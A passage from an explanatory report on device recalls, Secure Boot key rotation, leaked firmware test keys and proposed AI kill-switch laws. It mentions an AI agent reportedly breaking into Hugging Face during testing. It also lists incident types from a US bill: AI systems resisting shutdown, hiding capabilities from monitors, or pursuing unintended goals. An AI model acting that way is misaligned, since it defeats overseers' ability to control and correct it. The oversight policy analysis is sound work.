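FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)* uses "recall" for both corrections and removals. In a correction, someone repairs, adjusts, relabels or inspects the device where it is. In a removal, the device goes somewhere else. Telling owners to change a setting was a correction, and collecting the remotes was a removal. Other countries use the term differently. In Australia, Medtronic issued a "safety alert" in 2018 and a recall only in 2021, according to NDSS's *Urgent Medical Device Recall*.

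The FDA assigns each recall a class according to the danger. Class I means there is a reasonable probability of serious harm or death. Class II means the product may cause temporary or reversible harm, or that serious harm is only a remote possibility. Class III means the product is unlikely to harm anyone.

GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), a report by the US Congress's auditors, counted 3,934 device recalls that began between October 2019 and September 2024. Of these, 350 were in Class I, 3,468 in Class II and 116 in Class III. Manufacturers started all of them voluntarily. The FDA has ordered only four recalls since it gained the power to do so in 1990, and none since 1992.

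Manufacturers can send recall letters before the FDA classifies a recall. The FDA took an average of 45 business days to classify Class I recalls that began in fiscal 2020. It took about 15 months to classify the recall of Medtronic's remotes, and until then customers had only Medtronic's description of it as "lowest level".

The manufacturer also writes the recall plan, which specifies whether the recall extends to wholesalers, shops or the people who use the device. The FDA reviews the plan, but its officials told GAO that they have no legal power to make a manufacturer change the plan for a voluntary recall. In one case, a manufacturer wanted only to revise a device's instructions, while the FDA thought the device should come off the market. The manufacturer agreed after emails and several conference calls.

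Finding owners depends on records the manufacturer made years earlier. The FDA advises companies to mark products with batch codes and to keep distribution records for longer than people are likely to use the product. Even good records go out of date when people move or give a device away. GAO cites an article that describes recall letters going to the wrong person.

The manufacturer then has to find out whether people received the letter and followed its instructions. The FDA calls this an effectiveness check and defines five levels. At Level A the manufacturer contacts every recipient, at Level B between 10% and 100% of them, at Level C 10%, and at Level D 2%. Level E requires no check.

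A small sample can be informative in a large recall. Suppose a recall goes to 20,000 customers and 90% of them have followed the instructions. A Level D check would contact 400 of them and usually estimate that share to within three percentage points. If the recall goes to only 500 customers, a Level D check contacts ten, and there is a 35% chance that all ten have complied even though 50 customers have not. A sample can't identify everyone who ignored the letter, so a manufacturer that needs to reach them all has to use Level A.

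The FDA generally asks for a progress report every two to four weeks. The report should say how many people received the letter, how many replied, how many didn't, and how many products were returned or corrected. When the manufacturer thinks it has finished, it asks the FDA to terminate the recall. The FDA does so when it decides that the manufacturer has made all reasonable efforts and that it is reasonable to assume the products have been removed or corrected. A terminated recall therefore doesn't prove that every device is accounted for.

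The FDA also supervises recalls less closely than its procedures call for. Officials told GAO that they often don't review progress reports or make in-person checks because they have too few staff, and that closing recalls is on the "back burner". The FDA aims to close a recall within three months of the manufacturer finishing its work. It missed that target in 74% of cases, and for Class I recalls the wait averaged 263 business days. Delays at the FDA may account for some of the years that Medtronic's recall stayed open, although the public records don't show when Medtronic finished its work.

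### Why advice to switch it off was not enough

Medtronic said only that it had changed its mind "after further review", but its original advice clearly removed most of the remote's benefit. People used the remote so that they didn't have to touch the pump, yet the advice required them to get out the pump and turn on Easy Bolus before each remote dose, then turn it off afterwards. They could have taken the dose just as easily with the pump's own buttons. Less careful users probably left the setting on.

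Owners can also reverse a change of setting. A remote in a drawer is a dormant feature, since its owner may forget the warning and reconnect it years later. Returning the remote prevents this. The manufacturer can also count returned remotes, whereas it has to rely on owners to report that a setting is off.

Returning the remote only prevents new recordings of its signal. An attacker can replay an existing recording without the remote, and the pump would presumably still act on it. To make old recordings useless, the owner has to delete the remote's ID from the pump and switch off the remote option.

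Medtronic's instructions told users to take those steps before returning the remote, but its paperwork was less thorough. In its *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2021), the European version of the letter, Medtronic asked users to confirm that they had read and understood the notice, and to say either that they wanted to return a remote or that they had none. It didn't ask whether they had changed the pump's settings, which was the more important step. It also gave no option for people who had a remote and meant to keep it, although the company would have needed to know about them.

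### Devices that nobody can update

Regulators call products like the old MiniMed pumps legacy devices. In its 2023 guidance, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, defines a legacy device as one that nobody can reasonably protect against current cybersecurity threats. The definition doesn't depend on age alone, so a fairly new device can qualify if its maker can't update it.

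The guidance divides a device's life into development, support, limited support and end of support. In the support stage, the manufacturer sells the device and repairs its security flaws. Limited support begins when the manufacturer stops selling the device, after which it may be unable to repair every flaw. At the end of support, responsibility for security passes to the hospital or other healthcare provider, which has to replace the device, add other safeguards or accept the risk. Manufacturers are supposed to announce these dates well in advance so that hospitals can plan and budget for a replacement.

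This arrangement suits a hospital better than a person with one pump. A hospital can often move an old scanner to a separate network, and it may employ someone who knows how. A person with diabetes has to carry the pump in public and can do little more than watch for alerts. In January 2023, Medtronic sent owners a letter telling them that the pumps would be discontinued in April. The letter offered help with moving to a newer model, but it didn't say which responsibilities owners would have to take over if they kept the old one.

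American law has become stricter for new devices. Since March 2023, a company seeking FDA permission to sell a device that contains software and could connect to the internet has had to submit a plan for finding and fixing security flaws. It must also list the device's software components and be able to supply updates, including unscheduled ones for critical flaws. A manufacturer would now find it hard to get approval for a connected pump that it could never update. But these requirements apply only when a company files a new application, so they don't make old pumps repairable.

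### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

The same recall system covers medical devices that contain AI, such as software that looks for disease in scans. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, JAMA Health Forum, 2025) examines whether recalls of FDA-cleared AI devices were associated with a lack of clinical validation (evidence of how a device performs with patients) and with having a publicly traded manufacturer.

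They found that both were associated with recalls. *PROACTIVE-AI*, a later paper that builds on their data, describes them as the two strongest independent predictors of a recall. Devices without reported clinical validation had more recalls each, and the recalls tended to be larger.

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that 43 of 903 devices (4.8%) had been recalled, half of them within 1.2 years of authorization. The 1.2-year figure may make recalls look quicker than they are, because recently authorized devices haven't had time for a late recall.

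*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reports that 40 of 691 devices (5.8%) were recalled, for a total of 113 recalls. Software caused 85 of them. Some devices lost patients' scans or sent them to several patients, and others gave the wrong dose of a drug. Other reasons for recall included short battery life and a faulty locking mechanism. Because AI-enabled devices are often recalled for problems outside the AI, these totals can't show how often a model was at fault.

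Clinical testing may help prevent recalls, but the evidence doesn't prove that it does. A device that nobody has tested on patients is more likely to have undiscovered faults when it goes on sale. A follow-up cohort study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, also found that missing information on clinical studies was among the factors most strongly associated with recalls. *PROACTIVE-AI* trained a program to predict recalls and found that the number of patients in clinical trials was the most useful predictor. This agreement is weaker evidence than the paper suggests, because it describes the two methods as independent but used the dataset that Lee and colleagues had compiled.

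These studies were all observational, and companies that skip clinical testing may differ in other ways from those that don't. The result for publicly traded companies is even harder to interpret. These companies may rush products to market, or they may have more customers to report faults and more staff to investigate them.

A recall also requires somebody to notice a problem. *Benefit-Risk Reporting* found that 38.9% of the devices with reported adverse events had been recalled, compared with 4.0% of the others. A diagnostic model that becomes less accurate without anyone noticing, like the stale monitors Duan tested, might generate no reports and so never appear in these figures. The follow-up study's finding that few AI-enabled devices had been formally withdrawn from the market is therefore mildly reassuring at best.

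### Recalling an AI model

A company that hosts its own model can avoid most of this work. It can change the model for every user in minutes without knowing their addresses, then check its own records to see whether the change reached every server, which is as thorough as a Level A check and far cheaper.

Medtronic had to send pump owners a letter explaining what was wrong because it needed their help. Users of hosted services tend not to get such a letter, since the company can make the change without them, as Anthropic could when it disabled Claude's test phrase. An AI company that removes a control centrally should probably still notify customers, at least those who may have built something that relies on it.

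Businesses that run a model on their own servers under a contract are more like hospitals, because the developer knows who they are and can contact all of them. The developer should ask for more than a signed form, since a customer may have updated most of its machines and missed one, as Knight Capital did. A report of the version running on each server would be much better evidence.

Robots have serial numbers, so a maker can count them, though it may lose track of those that owners sell. If a robot connects to the internet, the maker can also check which software it has. The maker could then publish progress reports like those the FDA asks for, giving the number of robots that still have the old software.

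The comparison fails for model weights that anyone can download. Medtronic knew that it had sold 231,732 remotes, and each return left one fewer in circulation. A developer may know how many times people downloaded a file from its website, but not how many copies they made or passed on, and someone who deletes one copy may have another. The developer can stop new downloads from its site by taking the file down, but it has no list of owners to check and no way to tell when the recall is finished.

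Owners' motives differ too. Medtronic's remote was dangerous mainly to its owner, and returning it was free, so most owners had a good reason to cooperate. Even then, at least one person with a flawed pump preferred to keep the flaw. If a developer recalls a downloaded model because its safeguards are too weak, the people in danger may be strangers to whoever has the copy. Careful users would probably switch to the new version, but anyone who chose the model for its weak safeguards would have a strong reason to keep it.

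## Replacing the keys that guard computer start-up

Medtronic needed each owner's help to retire its remote control. Microsoft, by contrast, could use Windows Update to install most of the replacement keys for Secure Boot, a start-up safeguard in millions of computers, without the owners doing anything. Some computers couldn't accept the replacement keys. They still start normally with Secure Boot on, but they no longer get new protection against malware that attacks during start-up.

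### How Secure Boot works

When a computer starts, its firmware runs first and loads a small program called the boot loader, which loads Windows or another operating system. Malware that runs this early, called a bootkit, can disable security software before that software starts, and reinstalling Windows doesn't remove the bootkit. Secure Boot, which arrived with Windows 8, makes the firmware block any start-up software that lacks a trusted signature.

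A software company signs a program with a private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the program since. A certificate is a file that contains a public key, the name of its owner and an expiry date.

The firmware keeps its keys and certificates in four stores, which Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025) describes.

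| Store | What it holds | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Platform key | The master key | Usually the computer's maker |
| Key exchange keys | Keys that can authorize changes to the two lists below | Whoever holds the platform key |
| Allowed list | Certificates for trusted start-up software | Anyone with a key exchange key, including Microsoft |
| Revoked list | Programs and certificates to refuse | Anyone with a key exchange key, but mainly Microsoft |

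The firmware runs a program if its signature leads back to a certificate on the allowed list, unless the revoked list blocks it.

The BlackLotus bootkit shows why the revoked list is necessary. According to Eclypsium, a firmware-security company, BlackLotus exploited a flaw in Windows Boot Manager. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2023, but an attacker could replace the fixed version with an older one. The firmware would still run the older version because it carried a genuine Microsoft signature.

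To block an old boot manager, Microsoft prepares a new entry for the revoked list and signs it with its private key exchange key. Windows passes the entry to the firmware, which checks the signature and adds the entry to the list. If an attacker then installs the old boot manager, the firmware finds it on the list and does not run it. For BlackLotus, administrators had to start this process by hand, so installing the ordinary repair did not by itself block the old boot managers.

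Computer makers also build a revoked list into new firmware, and they don't all use the same one. Matrosov and Pagani (2025), in *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*, found that the list published by the UEFI Forum, the industry group behind the standard, lacked some of the entries in Microsoft's list. Makers that used the forum's list left their customers open to a publicly known attack for more than six months.

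### The certificates that expired in 2026

Windows computers have carried the same Microsoft certificates since Secure Boot began. Microsoft issued them in 2011, and all three expired in 2026.

| 2011 certificate | Expired | What it signs | 2023 replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Corporation KEK CA | 24 June | Changes to the allowed and revoked lists | Microsoft Corporation KEK 2K CA |
| Microsoft UEFI CA | 27 June | Other companies' boot loaders, and drivers stored on plug-in cards | Microsoft UEFI CA for boot loaders, Microsoft Option ROM UEFI CA for card drivers |
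| Microsoft Windows Production PCA | 19 October | The Windows boot loader | Windows UEFI CA |

Microsoft was late to start replacing its Secure Boot keys. In *Secure Boot and CA Rollover* (2026), Steve, who works on Secure Boot for the Linux distribution Debian, cites a common rule that an organization should begin replacing a certificate halfway through its life. For Microsoft's 15-year certificates, that was around the end of 2018. Microsoft created the new keys in 2023 and began signing other companies' boot loaders with them in October 2025, eight months before the old certificate expired.

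The computers kept starting because their firmware doesn't check expiry dates. Garrett, in *Secure boot certificate rollover is real but probably won't hurt you*, explains that a computer has no trustworthy way to determine the date when it starts. If the firmware enforced the dates, a wrong clock could make it reject the graphics card's driver. The screen would then stay blank, so the owner couldn't see to correct the clock. Many Linux machines were already starting with a certificate that had expired in 2024.

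### What an out-of-date machine loses

A machine without the new certificates still gets ordinary Windows updates, and Secure Boot still blocks the threats it blocked before. But according to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026), the machine can't get new protection for the start-up process, including changes to the revocation list and fixes for the boot manager.

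A machine that missed the replacement fails open without any visible sign. If researchers find a dangerous flaw in a signed boot loader next month, Microsoft can revoke it and up-to-date machines will block it, but this machine will still run it. The owner sees nothing unusual because Secure Boot is still on and still rejects unsigned software. Secure Boot on such a machine falls behind because attackers find new flaws, whereas a stale AI monitor loses accuracy because the model changes.

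Eclypsium, which sells a product that reads the firmware's lists, says that common security tools don't read them. The Windows Security app now shows a green check mark if the certificates are current and a yellow warning if the machine needs new firmware, so Eclypsium is out of date in saying that Windows shows only whether Secure Boot is on. Microsoft also introduced a tool that shows organizations which of their machines lack the certificates. Owners can find the problem if they look, but people with old, neglected computers are probably the least likely to do so.

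Turning Secure Boot off would make matters worse. Microsoft (2026) advises against it because the machine would lose its existing protection too.

### How Microsoft replaced them

Microsoft began including the new certificates in Windows updates in May 2025, but at first left administrators to apply them. It then applied them automatically in stages, because a faulty change to firmware settings can stop a computer from starting. Windows Latest's *Microsoft answers your questions as Secure Boot is set to expire* (2026) explains that the company sorted machines into "buckets" by details such as model, firmware version and firmware date. Once enough machines in a bucket had reported success, Microsoft updated that bucket automatically. Older models sometimes qualified sooner because their buckets were smaller, so Microsoft needed fewer reports to be confident.

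If Microsoft found a fault, it paused the rollout to the affected bucket. A machine's owner then usually had to wait for the maker to release new firmware, and installing it would move the machine to a different bucket. Two apparently identical laptops could therefore get the certificates months apart.

On each machine, a task that ran every 12 hours first added the new Windows certificate to the allowed list (Microsoft), because a machine that doesn't yet trust the new key can't start a boot manager signed with it. A machine can also fail to start later if its owner resets the firmware to factory settings that lack the new certificate. According to Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about the Secure Boot update process* (2025), the owner then has to restore the certificate from a recovery USB drive. Makers can prevent this by releasing firmware that includes the certificate in its factory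 settings.

Microsoft also needed the computer makers to authorize its new key exchange key with their platform keys. *Linux and Secure Boot certificate expiration* (Edge, 2025) reports that at least one maker had lost the private part of its platform key. The workaround is to replace the platform key itself. Richard Hughes, who runs a firmware-update service for Linux, called this "a terrible idea" for systems that use the key to verify a machine's state.

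### Failed updates and machines left behind

Windows Update had installed the new certificates on most compatible PCs by 10 July 2026, according to Clubic's *Microsoft reconnaît un problème avec les nouveaux certificats Secure Boot* (2026). Microsoft reports in *Refreshing the root of trust* (2026) that almost all devices shipped in 2025 already had them, but it doesn't appear to have published how many machines still lack them.

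The most specific figures come from Hughes, who reported in July 2025 that about 98% of key exchange key updates and 99% of allowed-list updates were succeeding. These figures cover attempts made through Linux tools, so they leave out machines that nobody tried to update. Even a 2% failure rate would mean 200,000 failures for every 10 million machines.

Some failures were serious. Windows Latest's *Microsoft and OEMs couldn't fix all Secure Boot errors* (2026) describes an administrator with more than 7,000 HP laptops whose tests of the update triggered BitLocker recovery. BitLocker, Windows' disk encryption, ties its key to measurements of the start-up process, so it can treat a legitimate change as tampering and lock the disk until someone enters a recovery key. On one model, restoring the previous firmware fixed the problem. Another administrator had about 700 HP laptops that accepted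 the new allowed-list certificates but not the new key exchange key.

These complaints come from a question-and-answer session, which attracts people with problems, so they don't show how common the failures were. But Microsoft's own cloud service, Azure, also had some virtual machines that couldn't complete the key exchange key update, and in July Microsoft still had no fix for them (Microsoft's *Known issues and resolutions for Secure Boot certificates updates* (2026)).

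Microsoft (2026) says that even a device its maker no longer supports can accept the certificates if its firmware works properly. If the firmware is faulty, though, the maker may never fix it. HP removed some older models from its list of supported devices after finding that their firmware memory had no room for the certificates. Dell won't supply new firmware for two older generations of its PowerEdge servers. Those servers may still get the certificates through Windows, but a reset could erase the certificates.

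Microsoft also excludes unsupported versions of Windows and machines with Secure Boot turned off. For Linux, Zaidi warns in *No, your Secure Boot certificate is not expiring in June* that some cloud providers fix a virtual machine's allowed list when they create the machine. Older virtual machines will therefore keep only the old certificate and reject any boot loader signed solely with the new key.

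### Is it too late to update?

Eclypsium describes a "permanent gap" in which machines that missed the June deadline keep their old lists forever unless the maker supplies new firmware. Some of Microsoft's wording supports this, including a statement on one page that security updates for start-up components "will no longer be possible" after the certificates expire (Microsoft).

In May 2026 a customer asked whether a "forgotten" computer switched on that December could still get the new certificates. Arden White, a Microsoft engineer, said it could (Microsoft 2026). Microsoft had signed the updates with the old keys, which the computer already trusts, and the firmware ignores their expiry dates. Microsoft's FAQ gives the same answer.

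White is very probably right. Garrett and Zaidi independently say that firmware doesn't enforce expiry dates. At the July session, three weeks after the key exchange certificate expired, HP's engineers were still telling customers how to install its replacement, which would have been pointless if the expiry had blocked the update.

Microsoft's statements make more sense if you separate old updates from new ones. Before the deadline, the company signed the update containing the new certificates, and that update keeps working. It will sign later revocations with the new key exchange key, which a machine must have before it can accept them. A forgotten computer can therefore install the new certificates first and then the revocations it missed.

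The gap could still be permanent for a machine that can't install the new key exchange key because its firmware is faulty or its maker never authorized the key. Garrett notes that Microsoft's general fallback can add the new certificate to the allowed list without the maker's help, but the machine still can't receive further revocations. So Eclypsium's warning is right about these machines, but much too broad.

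Microsoft could presumably have kept signing revocations with the old key, since firmware would accept them. It stopped because retiring old keys is good security practice. That seems reasonable in general, but it means the deadline's main effect on the machines left behind comes from Microsoft's policy, not a technical limit.

### Test keys in finished products

Replacing Microsoft's keys offers little protection if an attacker has the platform key, which can authorize changes to all the others. In July 2024, Binarly, the firmware-security company where Matrosov and Pagani work, disclosed that many manufacturers had shipped computers with a platform key meant only for testing, a problem it called PKfail.

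Most of the test keys came from AMI, which supplies firmware that computer makers adapt for their products. AMI labeled its certificates "DO NOT TRUST", and the makers should have replaced them before selling those products. Many didn't, and the keys shipped in more than 813 models between 2012 and 2024. Like Claude's test phrase, the keys were meant for developers but gave outsiders a way to interfere with a product.

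The danger became much greater when the private part of one of these keys leaked on GitHub. An attacker who has it can authorize their own key exchange key, use that to add malware to the allowed list, and bypass Secure Boot on any machine with the same platform key.

Binarly then set up a free website where people could upload firmware for checking. Pagani (2024), in *PKfail Two Months Later*, reports that 791 of 10,095 different firmware images contained a test key. That is 7.8%, although Pagani gives 8.5%, apparently by dividing by the number of safe images instead of the total. Of the 791, 230 contained the leaked key. People chose what to upload, so this isn't a random sample, but Binarly had found a similar share of about 10% in its own collection. The affected images included firmware for medical devices, cash machines and voting machines.

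The expiry dates on the test certificates were ineffective. The leaked certificate had expired in 2021. Another, from the firmware supplier Insyde, was valid for 18 months and expired in November 2012, yet Pagani found it in firmware for devices still on the market in 2024.

Public attention worked better. The share of affected firmware had been rising before Binarly's disclosure and fell sharply afterwards. By May 2025, Matrosov and Pagani had found no test keys in devices released that year. A maker can also repair an existing machine with a firmware update that replaces its platform key, but the owner has to install the update.

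Some hardware keys are much harder to replace. Intel's Boot Guard checks the firmware before it runs, using a key whose fingerprint the computer maker fuses into the hardware. Malware can't change this fingerprint, and the maker can't either, even if the private key leaks. In 2023 criminals published data stolen from the computer maker MSI, including four private Boot Guard keys that affected 116 devices. Matrosov and Pagani were still finding firmware that used leaked Boot Guard keys in 2025.

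A maker that fuses a single key into its hardware must protect the matching private key for as long as anyone uses that hardware. A safer design includes several keys and a way to disable a leaked one permanently. Using different keys for different products also limits the damage. Matrosov and Pagani found 6 different platform keys in Acer's firmware and 154 in Lenovo's. Acer has fewer private keys to guard, but one leak could force it to update far more machines.

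### Replace first, then revoke

If Microsoft had revoked the old Windows certificate before installing the new one, Windows would not have started. The safe order is to add the new certificate, install software signed with it, check that the machine starts, and only then revoke the old certificate.

Others who depend on the same keys have to follow this order too. An organization that starts its computers from a network server shouldn't switch the server to the new signature until every computer trusts that signature. But some new computers trust only the 2023 certificates, so they can't start the old software. Debian plans to solve this by putting both signatures on one boot loader. This should work on most machines, though Zaidi warns that some older firmware checks only the first signature.

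A computer with the 2023 certificate can still be vulnerable to BlackLotus if it also trusts the 2011 boot manager, according to System Center Dudes, a site for Windows administrators. A check that looks only for the new certificate would pass this computer. To confirm that the old key is retired, an administrator has to try starting the computer with software signed by the old key and see the attempt fail.

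### Preventing a return to an older version

A signature proves who made a program, but not whether it is the latest version. Makers can revoke bad versions one at a time, as Microsoft does with the revoked list, or they can store a minimum version number on the machine. If version 7 fixes a flaw, the machine raises its minimum to 7 and refuses versions 1 to 6, even though their signatures are valid. Some devices record the minimum by burning fuses, so nobody can lower it.

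But enforcing a strict minimum firmware version can also block a sensible repair. The HP administrator stopped the BitLocker problem on one model by restoring the previous firmware, which a strict minimum would have prevented. Makers should therefore wait until a new version has proved reliable before raising the minimum, and accept that the old version remains usable in the meantime.

AI companies have the same choice. A robot maker might sign every version of its control software, then discover that version 3 doesn't respond to the stop command when the robot's battery is low. If the robot checks only the signature, someone can reinstall version 3 even after the maker fixes the fault in version 4. Requiring a minimum version number would prevent that, but the maker would need to be confident that version 4 doesn't have a worse fault, because the robot couldn't go back to version 3.

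### Should an AI control expire?

An expiry date can limit how long a stolen key or an outdated method stays in use, though the 15-year life of Microsoft's certificates is far too long to help much. An expiry date also forces somebody to act. Without one, Microsoft might have put off replacing its keys even longer.

Suppression rules could benefit from that kind of pressure. If Google had set a two-year limit on its gorilla block in 2015, someone would have had to reconsider it in 2017. But ending the block automatically would have been reckless, because Google might not yet have fixed the labeling system. The date for such a rule should trigger a review, and the rule should stay on until someone decides to remove it.

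Automatic expiry makes more sense for permission to do something risky, such as letting a monitored AI agent send emails without approval. The permission could expire after 90 days or when the model changes, whichever comes first. If nobody has retested the monitor by then, a person has to approve the emails again, but the agent can keep drafting them and the rest of the product keeps working.

Another advantage of failing closed is that people notice. Even if an outage does 50 times as much harm per day as running without a control, a silent lapse can do more harm in total. If staff fix the outage in a day but overlook the lapse for a year, the lapse does about seven times as much harm. If an alarm gets them to repair the lapse within five days, the lapse does only a tenth as much harm as the outage. So failing open can be reasonable when an outage would do a lot of harm and running without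 the control would do little, as long as somebody has to answer the alarm.

An emergency stop shouldn't expire, because someone may need it the day after the deadline. An expiry date also shouldn't cut off the only way to install a replacement. Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027* (2026) warns that out-of-date computers will lose their connection to Windows Update when another set of certificates expires in May and June 2027. Owners of supported versions will still be able to download the necessary update from a separate catalogue, but they will have to know they need it.

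Enforcing any of these dates requires a clock that the user can't change. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers has such a clock, but a robot that works offline may not, and someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer can change the date.

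## Laws that require shutdown switches and long-term support

DJI could remove its no-fly limits because no law required them. Legislators in the United States, Britain and the European Union have proposed or passed rules that require some controls, or require companies to keep repairing what they have sold. A law about controls on a system that will be used for years should specify who maintains them, how often they must be tested and when the owner may remove them. None of the four main texts specifies all three.

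| Text | Status, December 2026 | Who maintains the control | Required testing | When it may be removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Kill Switch Act | In committee | The company offering the AI system | Only an audit after a shutdown order | No rule |
| UK "last-resort powers" clause | Proposed, but the government opposes it | Data-centre operators and AI providers | "Regular emergency exercises" | No rule |
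| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Passed, applies from December 2027 at the earliest | The provider builds it and the business using the system operates it | At intervals the provider sets | Not while the system is in use |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Passed, applies mostly from December 2027 | The manufacturer | Regular security tests during the support period | No rule |

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives on 23 July. It would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at American cloud prices. A company would have to comply if it offers such a system to others over the internet and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would write the rules within 90 days and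 revise them every year, acting through CISA, which published the warning about train brakes.

Covered companies would need to be able to stop the model from running, cut off all its users, suspend a single account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving the services that depend on it to an earlier version. Going back to an earlier version can make a failure worse. Knight Capital's staff spread Power Peg to seven more servers that way. A company that plans to go back to an old version in an emergency therefore has to keep testing that version too.

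The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Such incidents include a system interfering with an instruction to shut it down, hiding a capability from a monitor, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. They also include unintended behaviour that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage.

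The bill doesn't count incidents during structured testing, which may exclude the event behind it. Two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the breach began in an internal test that used an unreleased model. The bill's wording leaves unclear whether the incident still counted as a test once the agent reached someone else's computers.

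The bill would require companies to "maintain" their shutdown capability, but not to test it at any set interval. The department would not have to check that a switch worked until a company had used it to obey an order, so a bug like the one in Cloudflare's kill switch could go unnoticed until the switch was needed. The department could require testing in its yearly rules, and could use its powers of investigation to check sooner.

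Another clause gives companies less reason to look for faults. A technical defect doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, this would let a company neglect its switch for two years, discover during an emergency that it doesn't work, and owe nothing if it repaired the switch within 30 days. The maximum fine for disobeying an order is $20 million a day, so the clause could excuse up to $600 million in fines. Limiting the excuse to defects that companies find through their own tests would give them a reason to test.

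The fines may be too small to deter the largest companies. A company earning $50 billion a year from a system would lose about $137 million in revenue for each day the system was shut down, nearly seven times a fine of $20 million a day. But the department could also ask the Attorney General to sue, and a court order would be much harder to defy.

The bill has no expiry date and no procedure for retiring a switch. The duty would lapse when the department's yearly revision excluded the system, or when the system's revenue fell below the threshold. If the department counted each model separately, an old model that earned $450 million in one year would be exempt in the next, even if many businesses still relied on it. The people who understood an old system's controls are also more likely to have left, so the exemption would come at the wrong time. It would be better for the duty to last until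 the company stops running the model.

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants to pass it before the current Congress ends in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, a member will have to reintroduce it.

### The British proposal

Members of the UK Parliament have tried to add a similar power to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would tighten security rules for essential services. An early version by the Labour MP Alex Sobel, *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, put duties only on data-centre operators. Lord Clement-Jones, Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding then proposed a version in the House of Lords that also covers companies that deploy AI on a substantial scale (UK Parliament, *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee*, 2026).

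The amendment would allow ministers to order the shutdown of a data centre or a widely used AI system in an emergency. They could do so only if AI had at least partly caused a security or operational failure that carried a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption to essential services. Operators would have to install the equipment needed to carry out an order, provide secure channels for receiving it, and hold regular emergency exercises. Failure to comply could bring up to two years in prison.

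The exercises are an advantage over the American bill, although later regulations would have to define "regular" and specify how realistic an exercise must be. A rehearsal in which staff receive a pretend order but switch nothing off would test only the communications.

The amendment also has a rule for restarting, which the American bill lacks. A company would have to report what went wrong and take steps to prevent it from happening again before resuming operations. Neither text has a procedure for removing a switch that is no longer useful.

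ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* reports that Clement-Jones called the powers a "vital safety net" for halting a runaway system before it can compromise national infrastructure. The government rejected the idea on 11 September. Lloyd (2026), in *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'*, quotes the Cabinet Office as saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off". A spokesperson argued that blocking models in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which reproduces part of the BBC's report, quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks switching off access would do little to protect people from superintelligent systems built in the United States.

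That argument is strong if the danger comes from a hostile system abroad, but much weaker if it comes from an AI system that British hospitals or power companies use, because disconnecting that system would help even if the same model kept running in another country.

A-Team Insight, a trade publication, warns that a national order to disconnect an AI service might reach only one part of it if the model, control software and backups are elsewhere. Officials who don't know what depends on the system might have to choose between leaving it running and disabling services unrelated to the incident. This is a reason to hold more shutdown drills, since a good drill reveals dependencies that nobody had written down.

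The government's opposition makes the amendment unlikely to become law, but ministers may accept something narrower. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported three days before the rejection that ministers were exploring targeted measures on national security. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and "step in". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) also promises to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but its listed measures do not include a shutdown power.

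### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes AI used in hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. People must be able to override such a system's output and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. Cutting the power isn't always safe, since a humanoid robot can fall when it loses power.

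The provider must build these oversight measures into the system or specify them for the business that uses it. That business must assign the oversight to people with suitable training and authority. The provider's instructions must state the system's expected lifetime, what maintenance it needs and how often. The law therefore leaves the testing schedule to the provider, which knows the system best but has an interest in making it look easy to maintain.

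Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies for as long as the system is in use, so a business can't remove the stop function just because nobody has needed it. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but a postponement agreed that year moved the start to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers security in most products that contain software and can connect to a network, though not medical devices, which have their own rules. A manufacturer must declare a support period that reflects how long people are expected to use the product. This period must be at least five years unless the product's expected life is shorter. During that time the manufacturer must test the product's security regularly and repair vulnerabilities, normally without charge.

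Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have also had to report any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning about it, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. Most of the Act's other duties start on 11 December 2027.

This law would have helped owners of the Unitree Go1, because a radio cut-off that strangers can trigger is a security vulnerability. But a stop command that fails because of an ordinary programming mistake may not count as one, even though it could be just as dangerous.

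### A robot sold in 2028

Suppose a hotel in the EU buys a delivery robot on 1 October 2028 and uses it for twelve years. The manufacturer expects robots like this to last eight years, so it declares support until October 2036. Assume that the AI Act treats the robot as high-risk, which depends on what its AI does.

| Duty | When it ends |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer tests security and repairs vulnerabilities | October 2036 |
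| Manufacturer keeps the technical documents | October 2038 |
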